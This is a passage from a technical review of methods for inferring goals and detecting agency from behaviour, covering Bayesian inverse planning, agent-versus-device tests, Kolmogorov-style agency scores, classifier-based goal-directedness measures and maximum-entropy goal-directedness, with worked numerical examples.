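The heuristic does surprisingly well in the first two rows. On most trials all four models made similar predictions, because an alien on a direct route to B is also always moving towards B. Their predictions differed in mazes with a gap in the wall. When an alien had walked round the wall instead of through the gap, and its next moves suited A and B equally, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien that wanted B would have taken the short cut. Inverse planning reproduces this reasoning, whereas the heuristic no longer takes the detour into account and rates A and B about equally.

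Some of the low figures in the second row follow from the design. The fixed-goal and subgoal models had to give the same answer for every point on a path, so they could not match people who thought the alien had changed its mind. The third experiment favoured the subgoal model instead, because only that model could represent the kind of goal the paths suggested. The results are good evidence that people take efficiency into account, but weaker evidence that they use any one of these models.

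The subgoal model also has to avoid assigning a subgoal to every small deviation, because any path fits perfectly if the observer adds enough subgoals. The third maze had 136 squares, so if each was equally likely to be the subgoal, any particular square started with a penalty of ln 136, or about 4.9 nats. The evidence for that square had to outweigh the penalty, just as a goal in the earlier calculation had to save at least as many bits as it took to specify. Evidence built up faster from long detours than from short ones, and faster from several journeys through the same square from different starting points than from a single journey. People's confidence in the subgoal rose in much the same way.

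The best-fitting β ranged from 0.5 for the changing-goal model in the second experiment to 5 for the subgoal model in the third. Baker and colleagues had told participants in the second experiment that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, and suggested that this might have contributed to the low β. These values describe how rational participants expected the fictional aliens to be. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so a correlation of 0.97 shows that the model agrees with people, but not whether either would correctly identify the goals of a real system.

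### Adding beliefs

The mazes had no hidden areas, so the model could assume that the alien knew where everything was. People often act on false beliefs, so an observer again faces Dennett's circle of beliefs and desires. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by modelling how the agent forms its beliefs. The agent starts with some probability for each possible state of the world, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule using whatever is in its line of sight, and then plans. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state.

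For one observed action, the observer multiplies four probabilities:

P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The result is proportional to the joint posterior over beliefs, desires, percepts and the situation. An observer can no longer freely invent a belief to defend a guess about what the agent desires, because the belief has to follow from something the agent could have seen or from its starting assumptions.

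In the main example, a hungry student is choosing where to eat. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck from his office door, but he walks past it and round a building to look at the other space. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears in the scene. The model infers the same, since the detour only makes sense if he hoped for something better than Korean food and did not find it.

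Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this kind. In a second experiment, 176 people saw somebody search for a food cart and had to infer the locations of three carts that they themselves could not see. The researchers compared the full model with two versions that each lacked a component, and with a formula that mapped features of the movement directly onto ratings.

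| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Movement costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement features only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The last row slightly weakens the result, because a formula with no mental states matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model. But the formula needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters. The full model did well in both experiments with the same account of how agents see, think and move, so it is the better candidate for predicting what people will infer in a new setting.

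The researchers generated 78 scenarios and dropped five from the analysis because the paths were inconsistent with rational agency. That is reasonable in a study of how people attribute beliefs to agents, but the excluded scenarios are the most interesting ones for a detector. A detector would have to score such cases, and it would need a category for them besides the listed goals.

### Replacing the hand-built planner

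A maze or a car park is small enough for a researcher to write down every state, cost and rule of movement. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) identifies the reliance on such hand-built models as the main weakness of Bayesian inverse planning, and adds that performance can fall when real behaviour violates the models' assumptions. The method's main strength is that it represents beliefs and desires as explicit variables, so an observer can ask what the agent would have done with a different belief.

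Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, kept Bayes' rule but replaced the planner with a language model. The language model supplies the probability of the next action, given a description of a household scene, a goal and a belief. They trained a small model on simulated household activities, then used the change in its predictions after training to adjust the predictions of a much larger model, with up to 405 billion parameters. They tested the system on 600 questions about videos in which a person searches an apartment for objects. It answered 81.3 per cent correctly, which they reported as a 4.6 per cent improvement on the best earlier method. People answered 93.0 per cent correctly.

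This makes inverse planning usable where nobody could write out a cost function, but it changes what a likelihood means. An action in the maze is probable because it reaches the goal efficiently, whereas an action in the apartment is probable because a language model assigns it a high probability as a continuation, which may reflect habit or convention as well as efficiency. The system also compares only hypotheses about the person's goal and belief, and none of them allows for the figure in the video having no goals at all.

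In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) use inverse planning to model how people decide whether to watch others or search for themselves. Participants played a treasure hunt on a grid where a coloured barrier blocked some of the chests. Players needed an amulet to pass the barrier, and only one of several wizards had it. At each turn, a player could move or watch another character take a step. Expert characters knew which wizard had the amulet, but players did not know which chest each character wanted. The model assigned weights to a character's possible goals and beliefs, updated the weights after every step and simulated what further watching would reveal. It watched only when this was more efficient than searching.

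Across four experiments, the number of steps the model spent watching correlated with the number people spent, at 0.90 to 0.95. On a stricter measure, which also penalises errors in the absolute number, agreement over all four was 0.89. Versions of the model that didn't reason about goals, or didn't weigh how many moves their actions used, did considerably worse. In the first experiment, the version that reasoned about goals but ignored the moves used correlated with people at only 0.06, because it kept watching when the wizards were close enough to check in person. This is stronger evidence than ratings on a scale, since people had to use up moves to get the information. But the players knew from the start that the other characters had goals.

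### Why a goal posterior is not an agency score

In all these studies the observer assumes that there is an agent, but people can evidently detect one without being told it is there. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box, and most viewers described it as a story about characters chasing and fighting. Some later work tries to model how people detect agents before inferring their goals. Gao, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, proposed that vision searches the whole scene for movement that looks goal-directed and then selects some of it for closer inference about intentions.

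We can't take this step with Bayes' rule if every hypothesis is a goal. The posterior probabilities must add up to 1, so the method always assigns all the probability to the available goals, even when the object is a leaf.

An object sits on a line between two places, A and B, and takes three steps towards A. Suppose each step towards A has probability 0.8 if its goal is A and 0.2 if its goal is B. The likelihoods of the three steps are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.2³ = 0.008. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability of A is 0.512/0.520, or about 0.985, which looks like strong evidence of a goal.

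The observer can also consider a null model in which a steady wind blows the object. The wind is equally likely to blow towards A or B, and each step goes downwind with probability 0.9. To compare the agent model with the wind model, the observer needs the marginal likelihood of each, which is the average of its likelihoods over the possible goals or wind directions, weighted by their priors.

- Agent: ½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.2³ = 0.260
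- Wind: ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365

If an agent and a wind were equally probable at the start, the probability of an agent is now 0.260/(0.260 + 0.365), or 0.42, so the wind probably just blew the object towards A. The figure of 0.985 is still correct, but it applies only to which goal the object has, assuming it has one.

More steps towards A widen the gap. After ten, the posterior for A exceeds 0.99999, but the probability of an agent has fallen to 0.24, because wind predicts each step slightly better than the goal does. A weaker null model would have favoured an agent. If the only alternative were a coin toss at every step, the first three steps would have a likelihood of 0.125 under that model, and the probability of an agent would be 0.68.

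A better test is to move the object to the far side of A, so that both A and B lie in the direction it came from. Suppose it takes three steps back towards A. If its goal and the wind have not changed, the probability that it is an agent, given both trials, rises to 0.99. But if the wind could have turned between the trials, with either direction again equally likely, the probability is only 0.50. Further trials would still favour the agent, since only a goal predicts which way the object will go each time, but each would add only about a third of a nat of evidence.

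Baker and colleagues noted that their instructions had told participants to treat the circle as an agent, and they sketched a two-level model to remove that assumption. The upper level would choose between intentional, inanimate and other kinds of motion, and the lower level would find the best specific explanation of each kind, such as a goal. *Mental inference* takes a similar approach to working out what kind of mind something has. It uses Bayesian inference over several models of how behaviour arises, and tests this method with videos in the style of Heider and Simmel.

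The 2009 study made one such comparison, though only between kinds of goal. The subgoal model predicted the paths in the third experiment much better than the changing-goal model did, with a log marginal likelihood of −236.5 against −294.3. In each experiment, the model with the highest marginal likelihood also best matched people's judgements. The two measures can rank the other models differently. In the first experiment, the heuristic had the second-best correlation with people's judgements but gave the paths the lowest probability of all four models, with a log marginal likelihood of −778.5 against −641.9 for the changing-goal model. A detector needs the marginal likelihood because it measures how well a hypothesis predicts the behaviour itself.

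None of those four models described wind. An observer who already suspects wind can easily add a model of it, but an unfamiliar system could work in countless ways that nobody has thought to list. Laurent Orseau and colleagues addressed this by comparing goal-based explanations with a broad class of devices, which are systems described directly by how their outputs depend on their inputs.

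## How can behaviour show an agent rather than a device?

A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by saying that it wants to reach the ground, because that goal doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the stone with two artefacts. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room close to the setting". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a neural network that can play at a high level just by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. Even so, a mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" takes a few words.

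On this account, "agent" and "device" are two ways of describing the same system. A device description gives the outputs directly, while an agent description gives a utility function from which a planner computes them. Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to find out which kind of description better predicts a record of behaviour.

### Two mixtures and a posterior

The observer first lists the possible devices, gives each a prior weight and averages their likelihoods:

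M_d = Σ (weight of device d) × P(outputs | inputs, device d)

This average, called a mixture, is a marginal likelihood like the one for the wind. The observer does the same for a list of goals:

M_g = Σ (weight of goal u) × P(outputs | inputs, goal u)

An epsilon-greedy policy converts a goal into probabilities for actions. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, choosing uniformly at random among ties, and one of the other actions with probability ε. All mistakes in a given situation are equally likely, whereas the exponential rule of Baker and colleagues makes worse mistakes less likely.

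The observer doesn't know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. If there are two actions, one of them best, and the system takes the best one k times out of T, the average likelihood is 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)], where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T. The mouse in the corridor took the best action nine times out of ten, which gives 1/110, or about 0.0091. An observer who knew beforehand that it slips one time in ten would have given the same moves a likelihood of 0.039. Not knowing the error rate therefore lowers the log-likelihood by about 1.4 nats and shrinks the goal's lead over a coin toss from 3.7 nats to 2.2.

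Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior probability of one half, so the posterior is

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

and the probability of a device is the remainder. The two always add up to 1, so the test has no verdict of "neither".

### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the test in a gridworld, a small map of square cells with walls and four fixed balloons: red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right. The experimenters could make it follow any sequence of moves, so the trajectories illustrate which description fits a path best. They don't show whether the test can identify a hidden mechanism, because there isn't one.

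The list has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a planner that knows the whole map computes the best moves from every cell, given a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 otherwise.

The devices use much less information. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead, which can be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 contexts, and since a device can respond to each with any of four moves, there are 4^24, or roughly 10^14, deterministic tables. One of them repeats its last move until it meets a wall and then turns, so it travels along the walls. The mixture also includes devices that respond at random, with every set of response probabilities equally likely in advance. Averaged over all these devices, the probability of a move is the number of times the device has made that move in the current context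 plus 1, divided by the number of visits to that context plus 4. In a new context, every move therefore has probability 1/4. After six identical responses in a context, a seventh has probability 7/10.

A device description is therefore short if the system keeps meeting a few contexts and responding to each in the same way. Suppose a triangle repeatedly loops through a block of four empty cells. The cell ahead is always empty, so the triangle meets only four contexts, one for each last move. If it meets each context six times, the device mixture takes 17.7 nats to describe the 24 moves, while a random choice among four moves at every step would take 33.3.

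The next table gives each mixture's negative log likelihood, which is −ln of the probability it assigned to the moves. Lower figures mean better predictions, and the difference between the two figures is the evidence, in nats, for the mixture with the lower one.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 19.47 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 for agent |
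| To the blue balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 for agent |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 25.46 for device |
| Change of goal, with switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | 34.18 for agent |
| Same path, without switching | 64.49 | 92.14 | 27.66 for device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 2.47 for device |

As the calculation above would suggest, the goals predict the circling triangle's path very badly. The goal mixture did worse than a random choice among four moves, which would need 34.7 nats for 25 steps.

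Wall-following looks more purposeful, and Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. They think it stops looking like agency once somebody points out the reflex behind it. (Their printed posterior implies a margin of 17.24 nats, which does not match their likelihoods, but the device wins easily on either figure.) Part of the margin comes from the list of four goals, none of which involves walls. An agent that really did want to stay beside walls would therefore have received the same 45.55.

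The direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent by a factor of about 900. This is the smallest margin of any agent verdict in the table, because a direct route is short and often runs straight, so "keep going" predicts much of it. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of agency, a factor of about 100,000, even though it took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. Each mistake wastes one or two moves, so about 15 to 30 of its 66 moves were mistakes. But the blue balloon was hard to reach, and the devices could not account for the many correct turns on the way. Because the posterior adds up evidence over the whole record, a long route can score higher than a short one despite its mistakes.

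Baker and colleagues had found that people readily think an agent has changed its mind. In the fifth path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single goal explains both halves. Orseau and colleagues therefore used a mixture over all sequences of goals, in which the probability of a change at step t is 1/(t + 1). If the agent never changes its goal, allowing for changes lowers the log-probability of its moves by at most ln(t + 1) nats, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. On this path, it raises the log-probability by 61.8 nats. The observer's assumption that goals can change is therefore enough to shift the odds, for the same moves, from about 10^12 to 1 for a device to roughly 10^15 to 1 for an agent.

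The random path shows what happens when neither hypothesis fits. A random choice among four moves needs 138.6 nats for 100 steps, less than either mixture needed. If pure chance had been a third hypothesis with the same prior probability as the other two, it would have ended at about 0.95, with the device at 0.05 and the agent below 0.01. Without it, the test reports a device with probability 0.92. Once the device mixture has learned the frequencies in each context, it can imitate random choice exactly. An epsilon-greedy agent cannot, because it has a single ε (the best value was around 0.6), while random choice among four moves requires 0.75 in cells with one best move and 0.5 in cells with two. A longer random record would therefore push the probability of "device" towards 1. This may be acceptable, since a die is presumably a device, but a user needs the likelihoods as well as the posterior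 to tell a reflex that the mixture predicts well from noise that nothing predicts.

Another limit is the devices' short memory. They can't count steps or recognise where they are, whereas the hypothetical agents know the whole map. A clockwork toy with a stored list of moves that happened to lead to the magenta balloon would receive the same 6.85 nats for "agent" as a system that planned the route. A device class that included stored lists would describe the toy correctly, though each list would have a small weight because there are so many. Moving the balloon, like moving the mouse's cheese, would distinguish the toy from the planner.

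### Which prior over devices and goals?

The 24 contexts and four goals were chosen for this particular map. For a more general choice, Orseau and colleagues also considered the set of all computable devices, weighted by a prior that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed. A program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. If some program of ℓ bits predicts the system, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the record. The mixture therefore soon predicts almost as well as the best program, and the observer's initial bias matters less and less.

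Planners are programs too, which limits how much evidence behaviour can give for an agent over a device. Suppose we describe a system as an agent that pursues the utility function u. A programmer can combine u and a planner in one program that reads the inputs and prints the planner's choices. This program is a device, because it maps inputs to outputs, and it makes the same predictions as the agent description. It is longer than u by a fixed number of bits, c, for the planner. The device mixture therefore contains a copy of every agent, with a weight smaller by a factor of 2^c, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed about c bits. If the planner took 100 bits, the limit would be 69 nats, and a million further observations of a perfect goal-seeker could not raise the evidence above it. The limit also depends on the length of the shortest planner in the chosen programming language.

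Orseau and colleagues considered the speed prior as an alternative. This prior, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, also penalises a program for the time it takes to run. It therefore penalises a planner described as a device for all its computation, which greatly weakens the argument above. But the agent hypotheses still incur no penalty for planning, because the formula for M_g uses the best actions without counting the computation needed to find them. If an observer can redescribe any device as an agent, for instance as one whose goal is to behave like that device, then everything may look like an agent.

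As a remedy, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising agents more heavily, by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. Consider a system that a 20-bit goal and a device with a 30-bit penalty predict equally well. The original weights favour the goal by 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Doubling the exponent raises the goal's penalty to 40 bits, which favours the device by the same odds, and a multiplier of 1.5 would produce a tie. Orseau and colleagues offer the 2 as an example and don't derive it. The correction is reasonable as a patch, but the choice of multiplier decides many close cases.

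The starting assumption that agents and devices are equally likely matters less, because a longer record of behaviour can outweigh it, as it did for the mouse. If only one moving object in a hundred were an agent, the probability that the triangle on the direct route is an agent would still be about 0.91, instead of 0.999. Orseau and colleagues call the posterior subjective and accept that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

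### Goals for everything in the grid

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had already applied Bayes' rule to a similar question for a different purpose. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. In a world such as the Game of Life there is nothing but cells, so anyone who wants to apply this view there must first say which groups of cells have preferences and what they prefer. Oesterheld proposed to reverse Dennett's intentional stance:

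P(goal | structure) ∝ P(structure | goal) × P(goal)

A structure is any finite group of cells in a particular state. The likelihood is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with a given goal would pick this structure to exist at a given moment. The prior favours goals with short descriptions, and Solomonoff's prior is the suggested choice.

A structure of ten cells, each on or off, has 1,024 possible configurations. If only four of them serve a certain goal as well as possible, a perfectly rational chooser picks each with probability 1/4. If 512 serve it equally well, each has probability 1/512, and finding one of them is very little evidence of the goal. Oesterheld's example is entropy, which increases almost everywhere with or without the structure, so we don't usually say that a structure has the goal of increasing it. The prior gives less weight to goals tailored to one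 structure.

This method compares goals only with other goals, not with devices. The posterior probabilities of the utility functions therefore add up to 1 for every structure, even a patch of debris. Oesterheld expected meaningless structures like this to receive constant utility functions, which rate all outcomes equally and so don't affect what anyone ought to do. A chooser with a constant utility function has no reason to favour any structure and would presumably choose at random, giving each of the 1,024 a probability of 1/1,024. This makes the constant function a null model of pure chance. In the first example, the structure is 256 times more probable under the goal than under the constant function, an advantage of 8 bits. The goal has the higher posterior probability if it takes fewer than 8 extra bits to describe, even if a simple physical process with no purpose regularly produces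 the structure.

Oesterheld also treats "this structure has goal u" as equivalent to "somebody with goal u chose this structure". By that standard, a mousetrap has the goal of catching mice. Dennett might have accepted this, but a detector of agents would often need to tell a tool from its user, and the equivalence blurs that difference. The method is also impossible to compute exactly, and its likelihoods depend on what counts as a rational choice, which decision theorists still dispute.

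### The shortest policy that does as well

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposed a measure in which the goal has to compete with simple mechanisms. It applies to a complete policy instead of a record of behaviour. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. For a policy π, an observer chooses a utility function U and a set of prior beliefs M about the environment, and calculates

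K(the simplest policy that achieves at least as much expected U as π) − K(U, M)

The agency score is the highest value that any choice of U and M can reach. Suppose a goal and beliefs take 200 bits to describe, and the shortest program that does as well as π by that goal takes 900 bits. This interpretation scores 900 − 200 = 700. If a 150-bit reflex achieved the goal equally well, the score would be −50, and the observer would have to look for a better interpretation.

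Inventing a utility function that rewards behaving exactly like π does not produce a high score, because describing that function takes about as many bits as describing π itself, so the difference is zero or less. Kosoy suggests reading the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. For any policy that a computer can run, the score is at most about the length of the policy's shortest program. The score is infinite for AIXI, a theoretical, uncomputable agent that maximises its expected reward across all computable environments.

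In Orseau and colleagues' test, a rival device has to predict what the system does, whereas in Kosoy's it only has to achieve the goal as well as the system does, even if it behaves quite differently. Kosoy's measure is therefore closely tied to competence, because a clumsy goal-seeker scores low if some short program would reach the goal as often. A policy made of random choices can be very long to describe, but it achieves little by any simple standard, and Kosoy conjectured that randomly generated policies get low scores on average.

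One commenter objected that some very capable agents would also score low. A program that explicitly searches for the best plan can be short, and a programmer can make it search for longer by changing one number. Its Kolmogorov complexity therefore stays small, and so does its score. Kosoy agreed that this was important and called the current definition a toy model. A more realistic version would have to count computing time as well as program length, so that an explicit planner no longer counts as a simple mechanism. The speed prior was an attempt to solve much the same problem.

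Even an optimal policy doesn't determine what an agent wants. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is optimal for two utility functions, they must be essentially equivalent. Readers of the post found counterexamples. For instance, changing the utility of everything that follows an action the agent never takes may leave its policy optimal. Kosoy withdrew the conjecture as stated, though a weaker version might hold.

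### Random rewards against random policies

None of these general measures is practical for a large system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for one that they could estimate, and asked how somebody might have come to draw a given policy. The person could have picked every action at random. Alternatively, the person could have given every transition between states a random reward from −1 to 1 and then picked a policy that maximises the total. The score is the probability of the policy under random rewards divided by its probability under random choice:

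G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions)

A variant assigns nonzero rewards to only a few transitions. Such a sparse reward is a simple goal in the sense that it takes little to specify, and maximising it often requires looking several steps ahead.

An MDP with ten states and four actions has 4^10, or about a million, deterministic policies, so random choice picks each one with a probability of about one in a million. If random rewards led to a certain policy one time in a thousand, its score, the ratio of the two probabilities, would be about 1,000. Nobody can try all the rewards, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on equal numbers of policies produced by random rewards and policies chosen at random. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from rewards, p/(1 − p) estimates the score. A p of 0.8 gives a score of 4, or 1.4 nats.

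For their main test they generated 10,000 MDPs of this size. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leaves the system where it is. Half of the policies were optimal for some reward and half were random. The researchers gave the classifiers several kinds of information:

- the raw policy, together with the table of transitions
- how long the policy takes to enter a repeating loop, and how long the loop is
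- how many states the system can reach directly from those it visits, and whether the policy uses self-loops

Self-loops were the most useful feature, followed by the number of reachable states and the distance to a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression. Policies that scored as goal-directed tended to keep more states within reach and stay in place less often. Xu and Rivera welcomed this because earlier theoretical work had linked such behaviour to optimal policies that seek power.

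These features indicate goal-seeking only in worlds like those Xu and Rivera sampled. A watchman whose goal is to stay at his post uses a self-loop in the state he values, and a classifier that relies on self-loops would treat this as evidence against goal-seeking. The result also depended on the structure of the MDPs. When the researchers made the transitions random, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier had little to learn. Their features could not reliably separate sparse rewards from dense ones either.

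Xu and Rivera then tested their classifiers in Taxi, a standard environment with 500 states in which a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger. The classifiers could tell policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on dense ones. But when they altered 70 to 80 actions in ordinary Taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the scores hardly changed. A measure of goal-directedness should presumably drop when the taxi stops delivering passengers. Xu and Rivera called the Taxi results inconclusive and reported the loop test as evidence against their classifiers.

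Their last experiment used Llama-2-7B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023. They trained copies of it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and others from only one or ten random tokens. The researchers treated the first as a dense reward and the second as an analogue of a sparse one. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activations. On models trained with Orca-Math, a different set of problems, the classifier rated the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, the ten-token models next and the dense models last. Accuracy for dense training exceeded 70 per cent.

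This was an early attempt to apply such a score to a language model, and the correct ordering on new data is a real result. But the classifier detected how somebody had trained the model. A training signal from one token in a sentence doesn't give the model an outcome to pursue, and Xu and Rivera didn't test whether the sparsely trained copies behaved more like goal-seekers. They warned that the classifier might be picking up side effects of fine-tuning, and they had tried only one kind of model.

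Xu and Rivera's comparison also doesn't include simple reflexes. It uses random policies in place of devices, which they call rough and less elegant than Orseau and colleagues' mixture, but which means nobody has to list mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which introduced MEG, cites Orseau and colleagues' test as the most closely related earlier work, but it too leaves out the devices and compares a goal's predictions with chance.

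## How does maximum-entropy goal-directedness score a policy?

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) scores a policy by how much the hypothesis "this policy optimises utility function U" improves on chance in predicting it. Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt defined the score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. To turn a goal into probabilities for actions, Baker and colleagues used an exponential rule, and Orseau and colleagues used an epsilon-greedy one. MEG derives its rule from the general principle that a prediction should assume as little as possible beyond what one knows.

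### The most random model that fits

The underlying principle comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who proposed in 1957 that an observer should choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended this to sequences of decisions in order to infer a utility function from an expert's demonstrations, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. They described each situation by a list of features, such as a helicopter's position and speed, and assumed that utility is a weighted sum of them. Any policy that matches the expert's average features then earns the same expected utility as the expert, whatever the weights are. Many policies match, so they chose the most random one.

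The entropy in this method is "causal" because it counts only the uncertainty in each choice, given what the system could have observed by then. The entropy of the whole history would also include the randomness of the world. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that a model that maximised this larger quantity would give more probability to actions with uncertain outcomes. It would predict that a mouse prefers a risky path to a safe one, without evidence that the mouse likes risk.

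Ziebart and colleagues also proved that, for an observer who knows only a system's average features, the most random policy that fits them is the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst case is that an opponent picks the actual policy, among those that fit, to make the observer's predictions as bad as possible.

They tested the method on five simulated helicopter flights, made by adding noise to a controller designed for hovering. A rival method looked for a cost function that would make the flights optimal, but none existed, and the controller it learned performed poorly. The maximum-entropy model allowed for mistakes, and the controller based on it did at least as well as the demonstrated flights.

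MEG uses the same mathematics for a different question. Ziebart's method searches for the weights that best explain the behaviour, whereas MEG starts with any utility function, linear or not, and measures how well it predicts. The observer first considers every level of expected utility that some policy could attain. For each level, the observer finds the most random policy that attains it. These policies form a family that runs from the best possible performance, through random choice, to the worst. The observer then picks the member that best predicts the observed policy and subtracts the score of uniform guessing:

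MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(action | situation) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here π is the observed policy, m ranges over the family, and k is the number of actions available at each decision. The sum is over all decisions in one episode, and E_π is the average over episodes in which the system follows π.

Because the family covers every level of performance, the observer doesn't have to compare a clumsy system with an optimal one, as other measures do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for instance, measured how far agents' choices in grid worlds diverged from the optimal policy, and found that they diverged further in larger grids and with denser obstacles.

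### A mouse that finds the cheese four times in five

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The mouse's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. (The paper labels the matching policy with 0.8, which is the probability of getting the cheese, not the expected utility.) Various policies have this expected utility. One mouse might always find the cheese when it is on the left but find it 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. Its choices have an average entropy of 0.34 nats. A mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on both sides has an average entropy of 0.50 nats. No policy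 with an expected utility of 0.6 has higher entropy, so this policy is the member of the family for that utility level.

With a single decision, every member of the family has the exponential form that Baker and colleagues used, with its own value of the rationality parameter β:

P(towards the cheese) = exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)]

The odds of success are exp(2β) to 1. A success rate of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so β is ln 2, or about 0.693. With this β, the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500, compared with −0.693 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats. If the mouse always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite, the model predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0.693. A mouse that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.37, the same as the evidence per move in the corridor.

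The lopsided mouse also scores 0.193. The best model in the family gives each success a probability of 0.8 and each failure 0.2, and this mouse succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall. The same thing happens in any MDP. Gleave and Toyer's derivation shows that the average log-probability under a model of this kind depends on the observed behaviour only through the expected utility it earns. It follows that

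MEG_U(π) = entropy of uniform choice − highest entropy attainable at π's expected utility

For a fixed environment and utility function, MEG thus measures performance on a different scale, by how much randomness any system would have to give up to do as well. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) criticise MEG and several related measures for measuring performance, which arguably depends more on capability than on goal-directedness. Everitt also helped define MEG.

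### Why the score has to fit β

A utility function has no natural scale. Doubling every utility leaves all preferences between outcomes and gambles unchanged, so it shouldn't change an agency score. In Ziebart's method, the size of the utilities determines how random the model's choices are. This is a problem when an observer supplies a utility function and fixes β at 1, but not when the method learns the weights, because it then learns their size too. The table gives the advantage over a coin toss, in nats, for two mice.

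| Mouse | U, β fixed at 1 | 2U, β fixed at 1 | Either, β fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the cheese 80% of the time | 0.166 | −0.125 | 0.193 |
| Always gets the cheese | 0.566 | 0.675 | 0.693 |

Doubling the utilities makes the model assign lower probability to mistakes. This improves its predictions for the perfect mouse, which is the effect MacDermott and colleagues report. But it makes the goal a worse predictor than a coin toss for the mouse that errs one time in five. Fitting β removes the problem because the best β for 2U is half the best β for U, which makes the two models identical.

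Fixing β has another drawback when the utility isn't a weighted sum of features. Researchers often replace the sum with a neural network, which Gleave and Toyer say appears to work well in practice but loses the original maximum-entropy justification. MEG keeps a justification by treating the whole utility function, however complicated, as a single feature, so the model has to match only the function's average value.

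### Several decisions in a row

In an MDP, a choice also affects what the system can do next. Each member of the family is a softmax policy, which applies the same exponential rule to Q(s, a), the soft value of action a in state s. At the last decision, this is the expected utility of the action. At earlier decisions, it is

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ utility now + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(next state, each action)) ]

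The second term is a softened maximum. Baker and colleagues instead calculated the value of an action by assuming that the agent would act perfectly from the next step onwards.

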